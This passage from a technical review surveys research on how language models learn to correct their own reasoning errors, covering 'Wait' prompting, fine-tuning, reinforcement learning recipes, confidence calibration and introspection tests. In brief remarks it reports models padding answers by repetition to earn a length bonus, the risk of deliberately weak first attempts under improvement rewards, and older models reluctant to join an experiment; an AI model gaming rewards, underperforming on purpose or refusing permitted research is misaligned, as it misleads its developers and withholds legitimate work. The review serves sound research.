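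Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's response reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The table shows average accuracy on the benchmark's three sets of problems.

| Problems | Error in model's response | Same error in user's message | Error in model's response, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
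| Mathematics with errors from real model output | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. These results show that the models often had the knowledge to reach the right answer but did not use it unprompted.

Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the role of the speaker from the position in the conversation, so the results do not show that models treat an error differently because they "wrote" it. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a fresh response and can solve the whole problem again. When the error is in its own response, the model has often already stated an answer, and the most likely continuation is to stop. Adding "Wait" makes stopping unlikely.

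A model can also solve a problem again without noticing its error. Qiu and Agarwal had Qwen3 models continue from partial solutions that ended in a verified error, with and without a correct worked solution to consult. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered in 88.5% of attempts with the worked solution and 63.0% without it. But when the researchers asked models of three sizes whether such partial solutions were correct so far, the models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the erroneous ones, even with the worked solution in view. Some of these failures were responses the researchers could not parse.

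The benchmark tests only recovery from errors, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a correct answer wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that telling Llama 3.1-8B to reconsider its answers could make many correct ones wrong.

The effect is also much smaller for natural mistakes. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The models may have known enough to fix more of these errors, but the result suggests that a blind spot as large as 64.5% occurs mainly with planted errors.

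### Proposed causes of the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that contains few corrections. In five datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contained none of seven revision markers, including "wait", "but" and "hmm". In two collections of traces written by reasoning models, the median trace contained 30 markers in one and 170 in the other. These are raw counts, and reasoning traces are much longer than chat responses, so the difference in rate is smaller.

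To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. More than 98% of these traces were not about mathematics, yet the model did better on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit. The table compares this model's results on the school arithmetic problems with those of two models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on its own reasoning traces.

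| Model | Error in model's response | Same error in user's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1-8B after 5,306 traces | 36.3% | 55.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.9% | 69.2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 27.5% | About 88% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.6% | 88.9% | −3% |

After training on 5,306 traces, accuracy following an error in the model's response rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But part of the reduction in the blind spot came from worse performance when the error was in the user's message. Training on reasoning traces also teaches behaviors other than correction, such as continuing to work instead of stopping.

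Fine-tuning may tie the habit of correcting errors to a particular format. A Qwen3 model can use the same weights to answer with or without a long reasoning trace, depending on the template. Averaged over the three sets of problems, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after an error in its response 89.4% of the time in thinking mode but only 4.5% of the time in non-thinking mode. Adding "Wait" in non-thinking mode raised this to 79.3%.

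Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two networks by taking each network's average internal state when the error was in its own response and subtracting the average when the error was in the user's message. Shifting Llama 3.1-8B's state in the direction opposite to this difference raised its accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the state in either direction along this difference, so it must work mainly in another way.

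Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation of the blind spot, but its claims are inconsistent, so it doesn't explain Tsui's results. They represent an error as a disturbance in the network's internal state and use a quantity ρ to describe whether the disturbance grows or shrinks over the following tokens. They state that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a marker such as "wait" overcomes it if the marker's strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any added word would be enough. The proof of the threshold also derives the opposite condition, that the marker's strength must be below it.

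### An earlier experiment with corrections in pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already suggested in *Physics of Language Models* that the timing of the training matters. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each solution calculates a series of quantities, some of which depend on others. The models' typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the quantities it depends on.

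The researchers planted mistakes of this kind in the pretraining data, each followed by a marker for going back and then the right step. On one set of difficult problems, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free data to 94% when the chance of an error at each step was 50%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one trained with errors had fewer problems to learn from. Models trained at an error rate of 20% still made few errors themselves, going back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The researchers did not need to mask the errors during training.

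Ye and colleagues also found that detecting errors was easier than correcting them. With light additional training, a model trained only on correct solutions could indicate with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, although it detected only about 60% of its own mistakes. Having the model go back and try again whenever this signal showed an error raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%.

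Fine-tuning the model pretrained on error-free data with LoRA on examples of correction did not significantly improve it. Training all the weights did, but it took as much data as the original pretraining. The researchers concluded that developers should include corrections in pretraining.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's traces, reliably improves accuracy. In Kang and colleagues' second experiment, fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1-8B's average on the five benchmarks from 7.9% to about 26% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 35.3% to about 44%, regardless of the share of corrections in the data. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, described in the previous section, improved even more.

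Distilled models also responded better to planted errors in Tsui's comparison and in most of Jia and Mu's tests. Similarly, Kou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 distinguished planted errors from correct steps better after supervised fine-tuning and preference training than it had as a base model, though their comparison can't separate the effects of the two training stages.

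Imitation may also prepare a model to learn more from later reinforcement learning. In the Countdown experiments, Llama gained as much from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers as after fine-tuning on correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found almost no correlation between OLMo-2-1B's accuracy after fine-tuning and its accuracy after reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Both results suggest that the form of the traces matters more than their correctness, but the second study did not examine self-correction.

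### Reconciling the results

The starting model may explain why LoRA worked for Tsui but not for Ye and colleagues. Their model had not been trained on any corrections, while Tsui's, Llama 3.1-8B, had been pretrained on a far wider range of text. Adding "Wait" improved Llama's answers without any fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning probably revealed an ability the model already had. A few thousand examples may be enough to trigger such an ability but too few to create one.

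The source of the errors explains another part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' models often handled planted errors well, as Tsui's fine-tuned model did, and failed mainly on errors that a model had made. Distillation can improve accuracy without changing this pattern, because most of the gain can come from better first answers. Ye and colleagues' success with planted errors is harder to explain. Those errors were easy to check against the text already written, but so were the Sudoku errors that Qwen missed. Ye and colleagues may have succeeded because they used much more correction data in pretraining.

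Researchers could test these explanations together by fine-tuning four copies of one model on traces of equal length for the same problems. The first copy's traces would contain no corrections, the second's would correct planted errors, the third's would correct another model's errors, and the fourth's would correct the model's own errors. The researchers would measure how often each copy repairs its own errors and how often it changes correct steps. If only training on corrections of the model's own errors improved repair, the main obstacle would be the mismatch between artificial and real errors. If no kind of correction improved it, as Qiu and Agarwal's pilot suggests, the obstacle would be imitation itself or the model's limited ability to detect errors.

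## Reinforcement learning: rewards, losses and constraints

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, including the mistakes it really makes. This removes the mismatch between planted and real errors, one of the suspected obstacles in supervised fine-tuning. The model may still not learn to repair its mistakes, because solutions that needed no repair also receive the reward for a correct answer. The result depends on what developers reward, how much weight they give to long answers, which model they start from and how far they let training move it from that starting point.

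### Solving and deciding

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between sampling, in which a reasoning model writes a solution with a candidate answer, and deciding, in which the same network keeps the answer or tries again. Their two-stage decision-sampling hypothesis is that RL produces self-correction mainly by improving the decisions, which imitation trains poorly.

The four solutions to the counting problem that illustrated GRPO also show how it assigns credit to each job. The update applies the advantage of 1.73 to everything in the repaired solution, including the decision to try again after 70. It applies −0.58 to everything in the other three, including the decision to stop at 70. The model therefore becomes more likely to try again after 70 and less likely to stop there.

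Supervised fine-tuning on the successful solution would give every token a weight of 1. The model would learn to try again after 70, but the loss would not directly penalise stopping there. If other examples contained retries after a correct answer, the loss would reinforce those retries just as strongly.

Zhao and colleagues' formal argument relies on the KL penalty, which adds up how far each token's probability has moved from the reference model's. Suppose each attempt at the counting problem takes 200 tokens. A solution with two attempts has 400 sampling terms and two decision terms. If every term were 0.01, sampling would contribute 4 to the penalty and deciding 0.02. The researchers conclude that the penalty keeps sampling close to the reference model but barely restricts changes to decisions. They treat imitation as a similar sum with no reward to offset it, so decisions contribute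 too little to be learned well.

This argument treats the reward and the penalty differently. The reward's gradient for a 200-token attempt is also a sum of 200 terms, so sampling outweighs deciding in the reward as well. Deciding to try again also adds another 200 tokens, each of which increases the expected penalty. The study's equations include this future penalty, but its conclusion is based only on the immediate one. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same sum, arguing that a KL penalty lowers the total reward for longer responses and so can discourage long reasoning. These objections do not undermine the simpler contrast that RL penalises bad decisions and imitation does not.

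### The multiplication test

To test the hypothesis, Zhao and colleagues describe a model by three probabilities. An attempt is right with probability p_s. The model keeps a right answer with probability p_C and rejects a wrong one with probability p_W. Each round either ends with a right answer, ends with a wrong one or leads to another attempt, so:

Accuracy = p_s p_C / [p_s p_C + (1 − p_s)(1 − p_W)]

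If a model solves 20% of problems per attempt and always keeps right answers, its accuracy is 20% when it never rejects a wrong answer. If it rejects half of its wrong answers, its accuracy rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%, even though its attempts are no better.

Versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested on 100 problems of each of several other sizes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

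| Training | 3 × 3 digits | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning without reflection | 75 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning with reflection | 96 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| RL | 98 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 34 |

The RL model's first-attempt accuracy fell from about 80% to under 20% on larger numbers. It still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers on the hard problems, while the model fine-tuned with reflection almost stopped rejecting them. The formula also predicted the RL model's accuracy closely.

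Zhao and colleagues conclude that RL generalised further mainly because of better decisions, but their own formula suggests that better attempts mattered more on the larger problems. At 3 × 7 digits, the fine-tuned model scored 4%. It kept nearly all its right answers, so its first attempts can't have been right much more often than that. Rejecting half its wrong answers would have raised its accuracy to only about 8%. The RL model scored 72%. If it rejected half its wrong answers, about 56% of its attempts were right. RL improved both the attempts and the decisions about which to keep, but most of this gap comes from the better attempts.

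The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, but retries are more common on problems the model finds hard, and a model may repeat its mistake. Products of one size are fairly uniform, so the assumption is safer here than on a mixed benchmark. The method identifies decisions by phrases such as "Let me recompute" and treats each attempt as a unit, so it misses corrections made partway through an attempt.

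### Rewarding the correction itself

SCoRe, introduced by Kumar and colleagues in 2024, has the model attempt each problem twice, with extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* describes SCoRe as a response to two problems with fine-tuning on recorded corrections: the recorded errors differ from the model's own, and the model's behaviour can collapse into a narrow pattern. The same paper classes SCoRe as not teaching spontaneous correction, since the second attempt is built into the procedure.

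A model rewarded for improving its answer could learn to do badly on its first attempt and then fix it, so the training method also has to reward or protect the quality of the first attempt.

Later methods score the re-check itself instead of comparing two answers. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) first have a model criticise its own solutions, then fine-tune it on the critiques that reach the right answer. They then apply GRPO with a reward from GPT-4o, which scores each trace from 0 to 10. The score depends on truthful judgement of earlier steps, a valid fix, precise location of the error, rigorous verification, and progress rather than repetition. The largest penalty is for marking correct steps as wrong.

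For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the fine-tuning and to 65.1% after RL. The main results compare the final model with the model before RL, so the 3.4-point gain from RL includes any improvement that an ordinary correctness reward would have produced. Wang, Song and colleagues also report that the reflection reward needs to be combined with an outcome reward.

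Their measure of reflection, the Effective Reflection Ratio, is the share of all reflection keywords that appear in correct responses. It tends to rise with accuracy even if reflection stays the same. If every response contained ten keywords, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.6. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.50 while its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 63.1%. The accuracy gain alone would have raised the ratio only to about 0.32. The rest of the increase came from a change in where the keywords appeared. The average wrong response had 3.6 times as many as the average correct one before training and 1.7 times as many afterwards. This could mean less aimless re-checking on failed problems, but a keyword count can't show that more errors were repaired.

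Another approach trains ordinary reasoning before self-correction. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* first uses 10,000 pairs of right and wrong steps, then 8,416 pairs that favour fixing a wrong step over continuing from it. The researchers argue that a model that can't judge steps well will receive noisy signals if it has to learn to detect and repair errors at the same time.

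The training uses a fixed set of preference pairs rather than new attempts, although the researchers call it RL. The second stage raised Qwen2-7B-SFT's average on four benchmarks from 51.1% to 53.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's only from 51.9% to 52.0%. The researchers suggest that newer models gained less because they already corrected themselves more often.

### Rewarding longer responses

Ye, Pham and colleagues tested a much cruder incentive, a bonus for length. Their framework, called RLSP, adds it to the usual reward for a correct answer:

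R = 0.8 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (−C / number of tokens)

C is a positive constant. The second term is a penalty that shrinks as the response grows, so longer responses receive a higher reward whether or not they are correct. Each extra token adds less reward than the one before, and most of the reward still depends on correctness.

One study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems using PPO, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. When only correct answers were rewarded, responses did not lengthen and no backtracking or similar search behaviour was observed. When the reward included a length bonus, responses grew longer and this behaviour appeared. In one trace, the model calculates that one side of a rectangle has length zero, then notes that a rectangle must have some area. It goes back to an earlier step, finds two conflicting expressions for the same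 quantity, and eventually gives the correct answer, 141.

This result shows at most that RL can succeed without a separate stage of fine-tuning on examples of backtracking, which Llama-3.2-3B needed in the Countdown experiments. The model may still have learned from such examples in pretraining, since Ye, Pham and colleagues themselves say that pretraining data already contains backtracking and self-correction, though infrequently. Tsui's experiments also suggest that the ability can be present before RL, since adding "Wait" to a response made Llama 3.1-8B recover from many planted errors without further training. The length bonus probably gave a rare behaviour more opportunities to appear and earn a reward.

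The evidence is also thin, because the researchers measured response length and presented selected traces but did not report how often the model corrected itself. Models often learned to earn the bonus by repeating themselves, so the researchers also tried having GPT-4o reward effort and creativity. Their best Llama result came from fine-tuning on another reasoning model's traces and then using RL with that reward. The fine-tuning raised MATH-500 accuracy from 50.6% to 70.2%, and RL added only 3.2 points.

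Training with the correctness reward alone had different effects depending on the model and subject. Without any bonus, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses grew longer in mathematics but not in programming. A model may therefore need an extra incentive to explore in one subject but not in another.

### Ten base models under one recipe

Zeng and colleagues ran zero-RL training on ten base models with the same algorithm and settings, rewarding only correctness. They matched the difficulty of the training problems, about 8,000 per set, to each model's ability. They used GPT-4o to label behaviours in the models' responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The accuracy figures for seven of the models are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

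| Base model | Accuracy before → after | Labelled behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification and trying out cases rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification and trying out cases rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Mainly more division into subgoals |
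| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Frequent from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Frequent from the start, little change |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% → 18.6% | Rare throughout |

Accuracy rose by about 15 points in Qwen2.5-7B, although these behaviours changed little, and by 13 points in Mistral-7B-v0.1, which showed hardly any of them. Higher accuracy after RL is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to check its work.

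Mistral-Small-24B comes closest to showing that RL can create the behaviour, although a rate of almost zero in a few hundred responses can't rule out rare cases. Its reflection also took an unusual form. Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the trained model. The few genuine uses came after the final answer, and the rest were in garbled text. In a trace from Zeng and colleagues, the model instead substitutes its solution into the original expression, finds that it fails and writes "let's try another possibility".

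The rise in verification in Llama-3.1-8B seems to conflict with the RLSP result, where a correctness reward alone produced no search behaviour. The starting checkpoints may explain this, since Zeng and colleagues began with the base model and Ye, Pham and colleagues with the instruction-tuned version. Zeng and colleagues also gave Mistral-Small-24B 0, 100 or 500 steps of fine-tuning on short worked solutions before the same RL. The fine-tuned versions were more accurate than the version without fine-tuning at the start of RL but less accurate at the end, and their rates of verification and backtracking peaked lower. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, verification declined late in the RL run. Because the runs differed only in the fine-tuning, this is good evidence that imitating short, clean solutions can suppress checking. This evidence doesn't apply to fine-tuning on long traces that contain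 checks.

The problems and the reward rules also have to suit the model. On hard problems, Mistral-7B-v0.1 rarely earned a reward, and its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hard problems, and its responses became shorter on the easiest set. Zeng and colleagues tried a reward of −1 for any answer not enclosed in a box. Llama-3.1-8B failed to learn under this rule, probably because the rule penalized correct solutions in the wrong format along with wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy and response length still fell later in training.

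### Exploration

Methods that explore more can give RL more corrections to reinforce. After RL, Mistral-Small-24B's solve rate was still 13 to 30 percentage points higher than its base model's when both had up to 128 attempts per problem. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that training did more than favour answers the base model already gave often.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, allowed the model 1,024 attempts per problem and found two phases in zero-RL. The share of problems it solved at least once grew early in training, then levelled off while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. They conclude that RL first uncovers abilities dormant after pretraining and then makes the model use them more reliably. However, a model could solve new problems through better first attempts, so neither result shows that it learned new ways to repair errors.

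GRPO's clipping also affects exploration. With a margin of 20%, a "wait" token with a probability of 0.1% would rise only to 0.12% in one update before clipping took effect. Tang and colleagues use a rule that limits the weight of such a token but still reinforces it. In their tests, algorithms that favoured improbable tokens in this way learned faster than ordinary GRPO but were less stable. Tang and colleagues did not track "wait" or any other revision marker, so a faster rise in re-checking is plausible but untested.

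### Token-level and sample-level losses

Tang and colleagues trained Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a model with a trillion parameters, in several stages:

1. RL on the base model raised the limit on response length in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The loss gave every token equal weight, and a weak KL penalty tied the model to a reference copy that the researchers replaced every 400 steps.
2. In self-distillation, they collected the shortest correct solution to each problem and had the model remove redundant parts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the results.
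3. A second round of RL gave every response equal weight, whatever its length, and had no KL penalty.
4. A third round trained the model to work within three different length limits.

Accuracy on AIME 2026 was 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after self-distillation and 92.5% after the second round of RL. The third round slightly lowered the best score. Accuracy rose after the researchers used self-distillation to remove some of the repeated verification. This fits the finding that many re-checks only confirm an answer.

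The change of loss between the two rounds affects how much weight long solutions get. Suppose two correct solutions each have an advantage of 1. One takes 500 tokens and the other, which includes a re-check, takes 2,000. A token-level loss sums the advantage over every token, so the longer solution gets four times the total weight. A sample-level loss divides that sum by the number of tokens, so both solutions get a total weight of 1. The token-level loss favours re-checking here only because it favours length, and 1,500 tokens of repetition would add the same weight.

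Comparisons on a smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters, support this. The token-level loss made responses much longer, while the sample-level loss kept their length flat. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response but barely increased the reward. Responses grew longer even on problems the model already solved easily, a pattern that the section on changing strategy covers.

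The format reward's definition of a finished answer also had a large effect. When the reward did not require the response to end properly, the model added endless garbled text after its answer, and the reward stopped improving. Requiring a proper ending fixed this. In their ablations, which change one ingredient at a time, Tang and colleagues measured length, reward and stability, but not how often the model corrected an error. The trillion-parameter model's traces include self-verification, but the researchers present these traces as examples and don't test which training choice produced the self-verification.

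### The KL penalty and training collapse

The 104-billion-parameter training run was stable with a KL penalty but collapsed without it. One program generated the responses and another calculated the updates, and small numerical differences between them gave the same token slightly different probabilities. Without the penalty, the gap between these probabilities widened, the model's choices lost their variety and the reward crashed.

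A second correction addressed the gap directly by calculating each probability ratio from the two programs' actual values, and it kept training stable throughout. Without it, training collapsed within about 800 steps. Another fix delayed the collapse until about step 2,700.

The penalty is not always necessary, since Ring-2.5-1T-Zero's second round of RL was stable without it, although that round also started from the distilled model and used a sample-level loss. The collapse therefore shows that the penalty can prevent a particular numerical failure. It gives little support to the decision-sampling hypothesis, which is that the penalty matters because it leaves decisions free to change. Testing this hypothesis would require stable runs with different penalties and a measure of how often each model rejects its wrong answers.

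### What recipes do to an inherited "wait"

Kou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that RL recipes affect a visible sign of re-checking. They compared models that already wrote "wait" before RL.

| Starting model | RL recipe | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B base | Released zero-RL | 4.9 → 12.4 |
| MiMo-7B base | Released zero-RL | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| MiMo-7B after fine-tuning | Released RL | 3.77 → 6.65 |
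| Olmo 3 7B Think before RL | Released RL | 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think before RL | Released RL | 4.5 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B taught "wait" | The researchers' GRPO | 7.52 → 0 |

GRPO could make a model write "wait" more often without making the word more useful, because it reinforces the word wherever it appears in a successful solution, including after correct steps. In Olmo 3's zero-RL run, sentences that began with "wait" shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, and chains such as "Wait, wait" became more common. But the word also became a more sensitive signal of planted errors in that run, so indiscriminate reinforcement can't fully explain the change in its use.

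The researchers then trained the same Olmo 3 base model with their own GRPO recipe and no KL penalty. After 400 steps, the rate of "wait" was 0.81 times the base model's, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the released run. Since both runs started from the same model, the difference must come from some part of the recipe or from chance variation between single runs.

The missing KL penalty has not been shown to cause the increase. In a further run with a small penalty, the word appeared at 0.97 times the base model's rate over all responses and 1.13 times over finished ones. Both figures are well below the released run's, but the result was undetermined under the rules the researchers had set in advance. The released recipe also differed in other ways, any of which could have made the word more frequent.

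The last row of the table comes from a continuation of the experiment in which Kou and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "Wait," by fine-tuning it on 512 solutions. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word no longer appeared in a sample of about 3 million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The limit on response length could also have explained the fall in "Wait". Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so RL favored shorter responses, and the average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. "Wait" still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, so the length limit is an unlikely cause.

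They also replaced "Wait," with the neutral opener "Next," in the fine-tuning examples. RL removed most of those openers too, but about 12% remained. Some of the loss of "Wait," therefore seems to come from a general return to the model's earlier style, and the rest from an effect specific to that word.

The fine-tuning solutions were all correct and used "Wait," only to open sentences, so the model had little chance to learn that a correction should follow the word. RL may have removed the word because it did not improve accuracy. Repeating the experiment with solutions in which "wait" introduces a real correction would test whether the same training also removes a useful habit.

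## Training that affects confidence and introspection

A model that writes "wait" mainly after mistakes must have some signal that distinguishes mistakes from correct steps. Training on examples of re-checking or with rewards for correct answers affects that signal only indirectly. Some researchers have instead trained models to estimate their chance of being right. Others have tested whether a model can notice when experimenters change its internal states, and which stage of training gives it that ability.

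Confidence is calibrated if, among answers that a model rates at 70%, about 70% are right. It discriminates if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gets 70% of questions right and states 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Self-correction depends on discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

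### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The five datasets covered science questions with 4 or 10 options, medical questions with 4, and arithmetic with 4 or 10. The models made each prediction before answering and without any written reasoning. The researchers added LoRA weights and a probe that read the final internal state to each model, and trained both to match the probability the original model gave to the correct option.

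On topics held out of training, the correlation between the models' confidence estimates and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Some of the gain may come from using a probe after training, since the untrained models had to state their estimates as percentages.

The trained predictions often followed something other than accuracy, which the researchers call output consistency:

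Consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

Suppose the counting problem comes with the options 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the correct answer is 60. A model that always counts the shared multiples twice gives 70 a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its accuracy on this question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. Its consistency would be the same if it gave 60 the 97% instead. Confidence based on consistency is therefore high in both cases, while confidence based on accuracy would be low when the model favors 70.

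On the medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. The training data had nothing as similar to held-out medical topics such as ophthalmology. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the predictions again followed consistency.

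Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to other datasets. On science and medicine, accuracy tracking appeared later and did not extend beyond the training questions. The models seem to have learned which of those questions they got wrong, as an outside observer could from a record of their answers. On arithmetic, accuracy tracking appeared almost at once and extended to the held-out topic. It largely disappeared when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, but consistency tracking remained.

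A signal of this kind could prompt a re-check when a model is uncertain between answers, but not when it is confident in a wrong one. Wu and colleagues found a similar limit in their fine-tuned models, which often missed the kinds of errors that models make themselves. The accuracy-prediction study is only indirect evidence about reasoning, because its models recalled facts or did short sums without writing a reasoning trace. The added weights also left the models unable to answer questions, so the study could not show whether better accuracy prediction leads to better answers.

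### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Ordinary RLVR does not reward a model for expressing doubt. A wrong answer scores zero whether it is hesitant or confident, and so does declining to answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that RLVR makes models too confident in wrong answers.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* suggests that the effect of reasoning training varies between models. Models could keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. The instruct version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model withdrew wrong answers 29.5 percentage points more often than right ones. The thinking version kept nearly every answer, so its difference was only 1.5 points. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers on five tests, although it got every item right on four of them. Each model was tested only once.

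To counter overconfidence, developers can also reward a model for stating accurate confidence in its answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the Brier score, which penalises a model by (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model solves 60% of problems of a certain kind and always states 100% confidence, its average penalty is 0.4. If it states 60% instead, the average falls to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the lowest it can reach without solving more problems.

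The choice of penalty affects whether training encourages overconfidence. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds a confidence reward to rewards for correctness and format, and mainly uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the probability of being correct as the penalty. This would encourage overconfidence if the distance were measured against single outcomes. The model in the example would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Estimating the probability from several attempts at the same problem avoids this.

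Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration push the weights in conflicting directions. This could happen because of how GRPO assigns credit. Suppose all four sampled solutions to the counting problem give the wrong answer, 70, one with 10% confidence and the others with 90%. Under a correctness reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. With a Brier penalty, the low-confidence solution gets a reward of −0.01 and the other three get −0.81, which gives the low-confidence solution an advantage of 1.73. The update then makes both its low confidence and its double-counting error more probable. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, separates the two objectives. On mathematics and programming, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

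Models trained with calibration rewards may still fail to express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that their stated confidence collapses to a few values, which they use for both right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this bunching persists throughout reinforcement learning and limits exploration. It persists because GRPO can reinforce only the confidence values that a model samples, which is similar to the problem with rare re-checks.

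The *Pitfalls* paper proposes a round of fine-tuning called CalibSFT. It trains the model's confidence on all responses but its reasoning and answers only on correct ones, so the model learns to be unsure of a wrong solution without learning to write it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes CREDO, which reads confidence from the model in a form that training can adjust directly, without sampling it as text. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome contradicts the model's confidence. In the paper's comparisons on mathematics and programming, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration, so the conflict between them is probably avoidable. However, neither measure counts repaired errors, so the higher accuracy could come entirely from better first attempts.

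### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a change in their own internal states, rather than predict the accuracy of their answers. Lindsey recorded the activity that a concept such as "bread" produces in a model, added it to the model's internal state during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model had to report the injection before its own output could reveal the concept.

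Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. Performance depended on training as well as capability. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better, although they shared the same pretrained network.

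In another of these experiments, which is closer to error detection, Lindsey placed an out-of-place word in the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it had not. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier internal states, the model tended to say it had meant the word. The model therefore seems to compare its output with what it had been about to write. This comparison could help a model notice an error planted by an experimenter, but it would not reveal an error the model intended to write.

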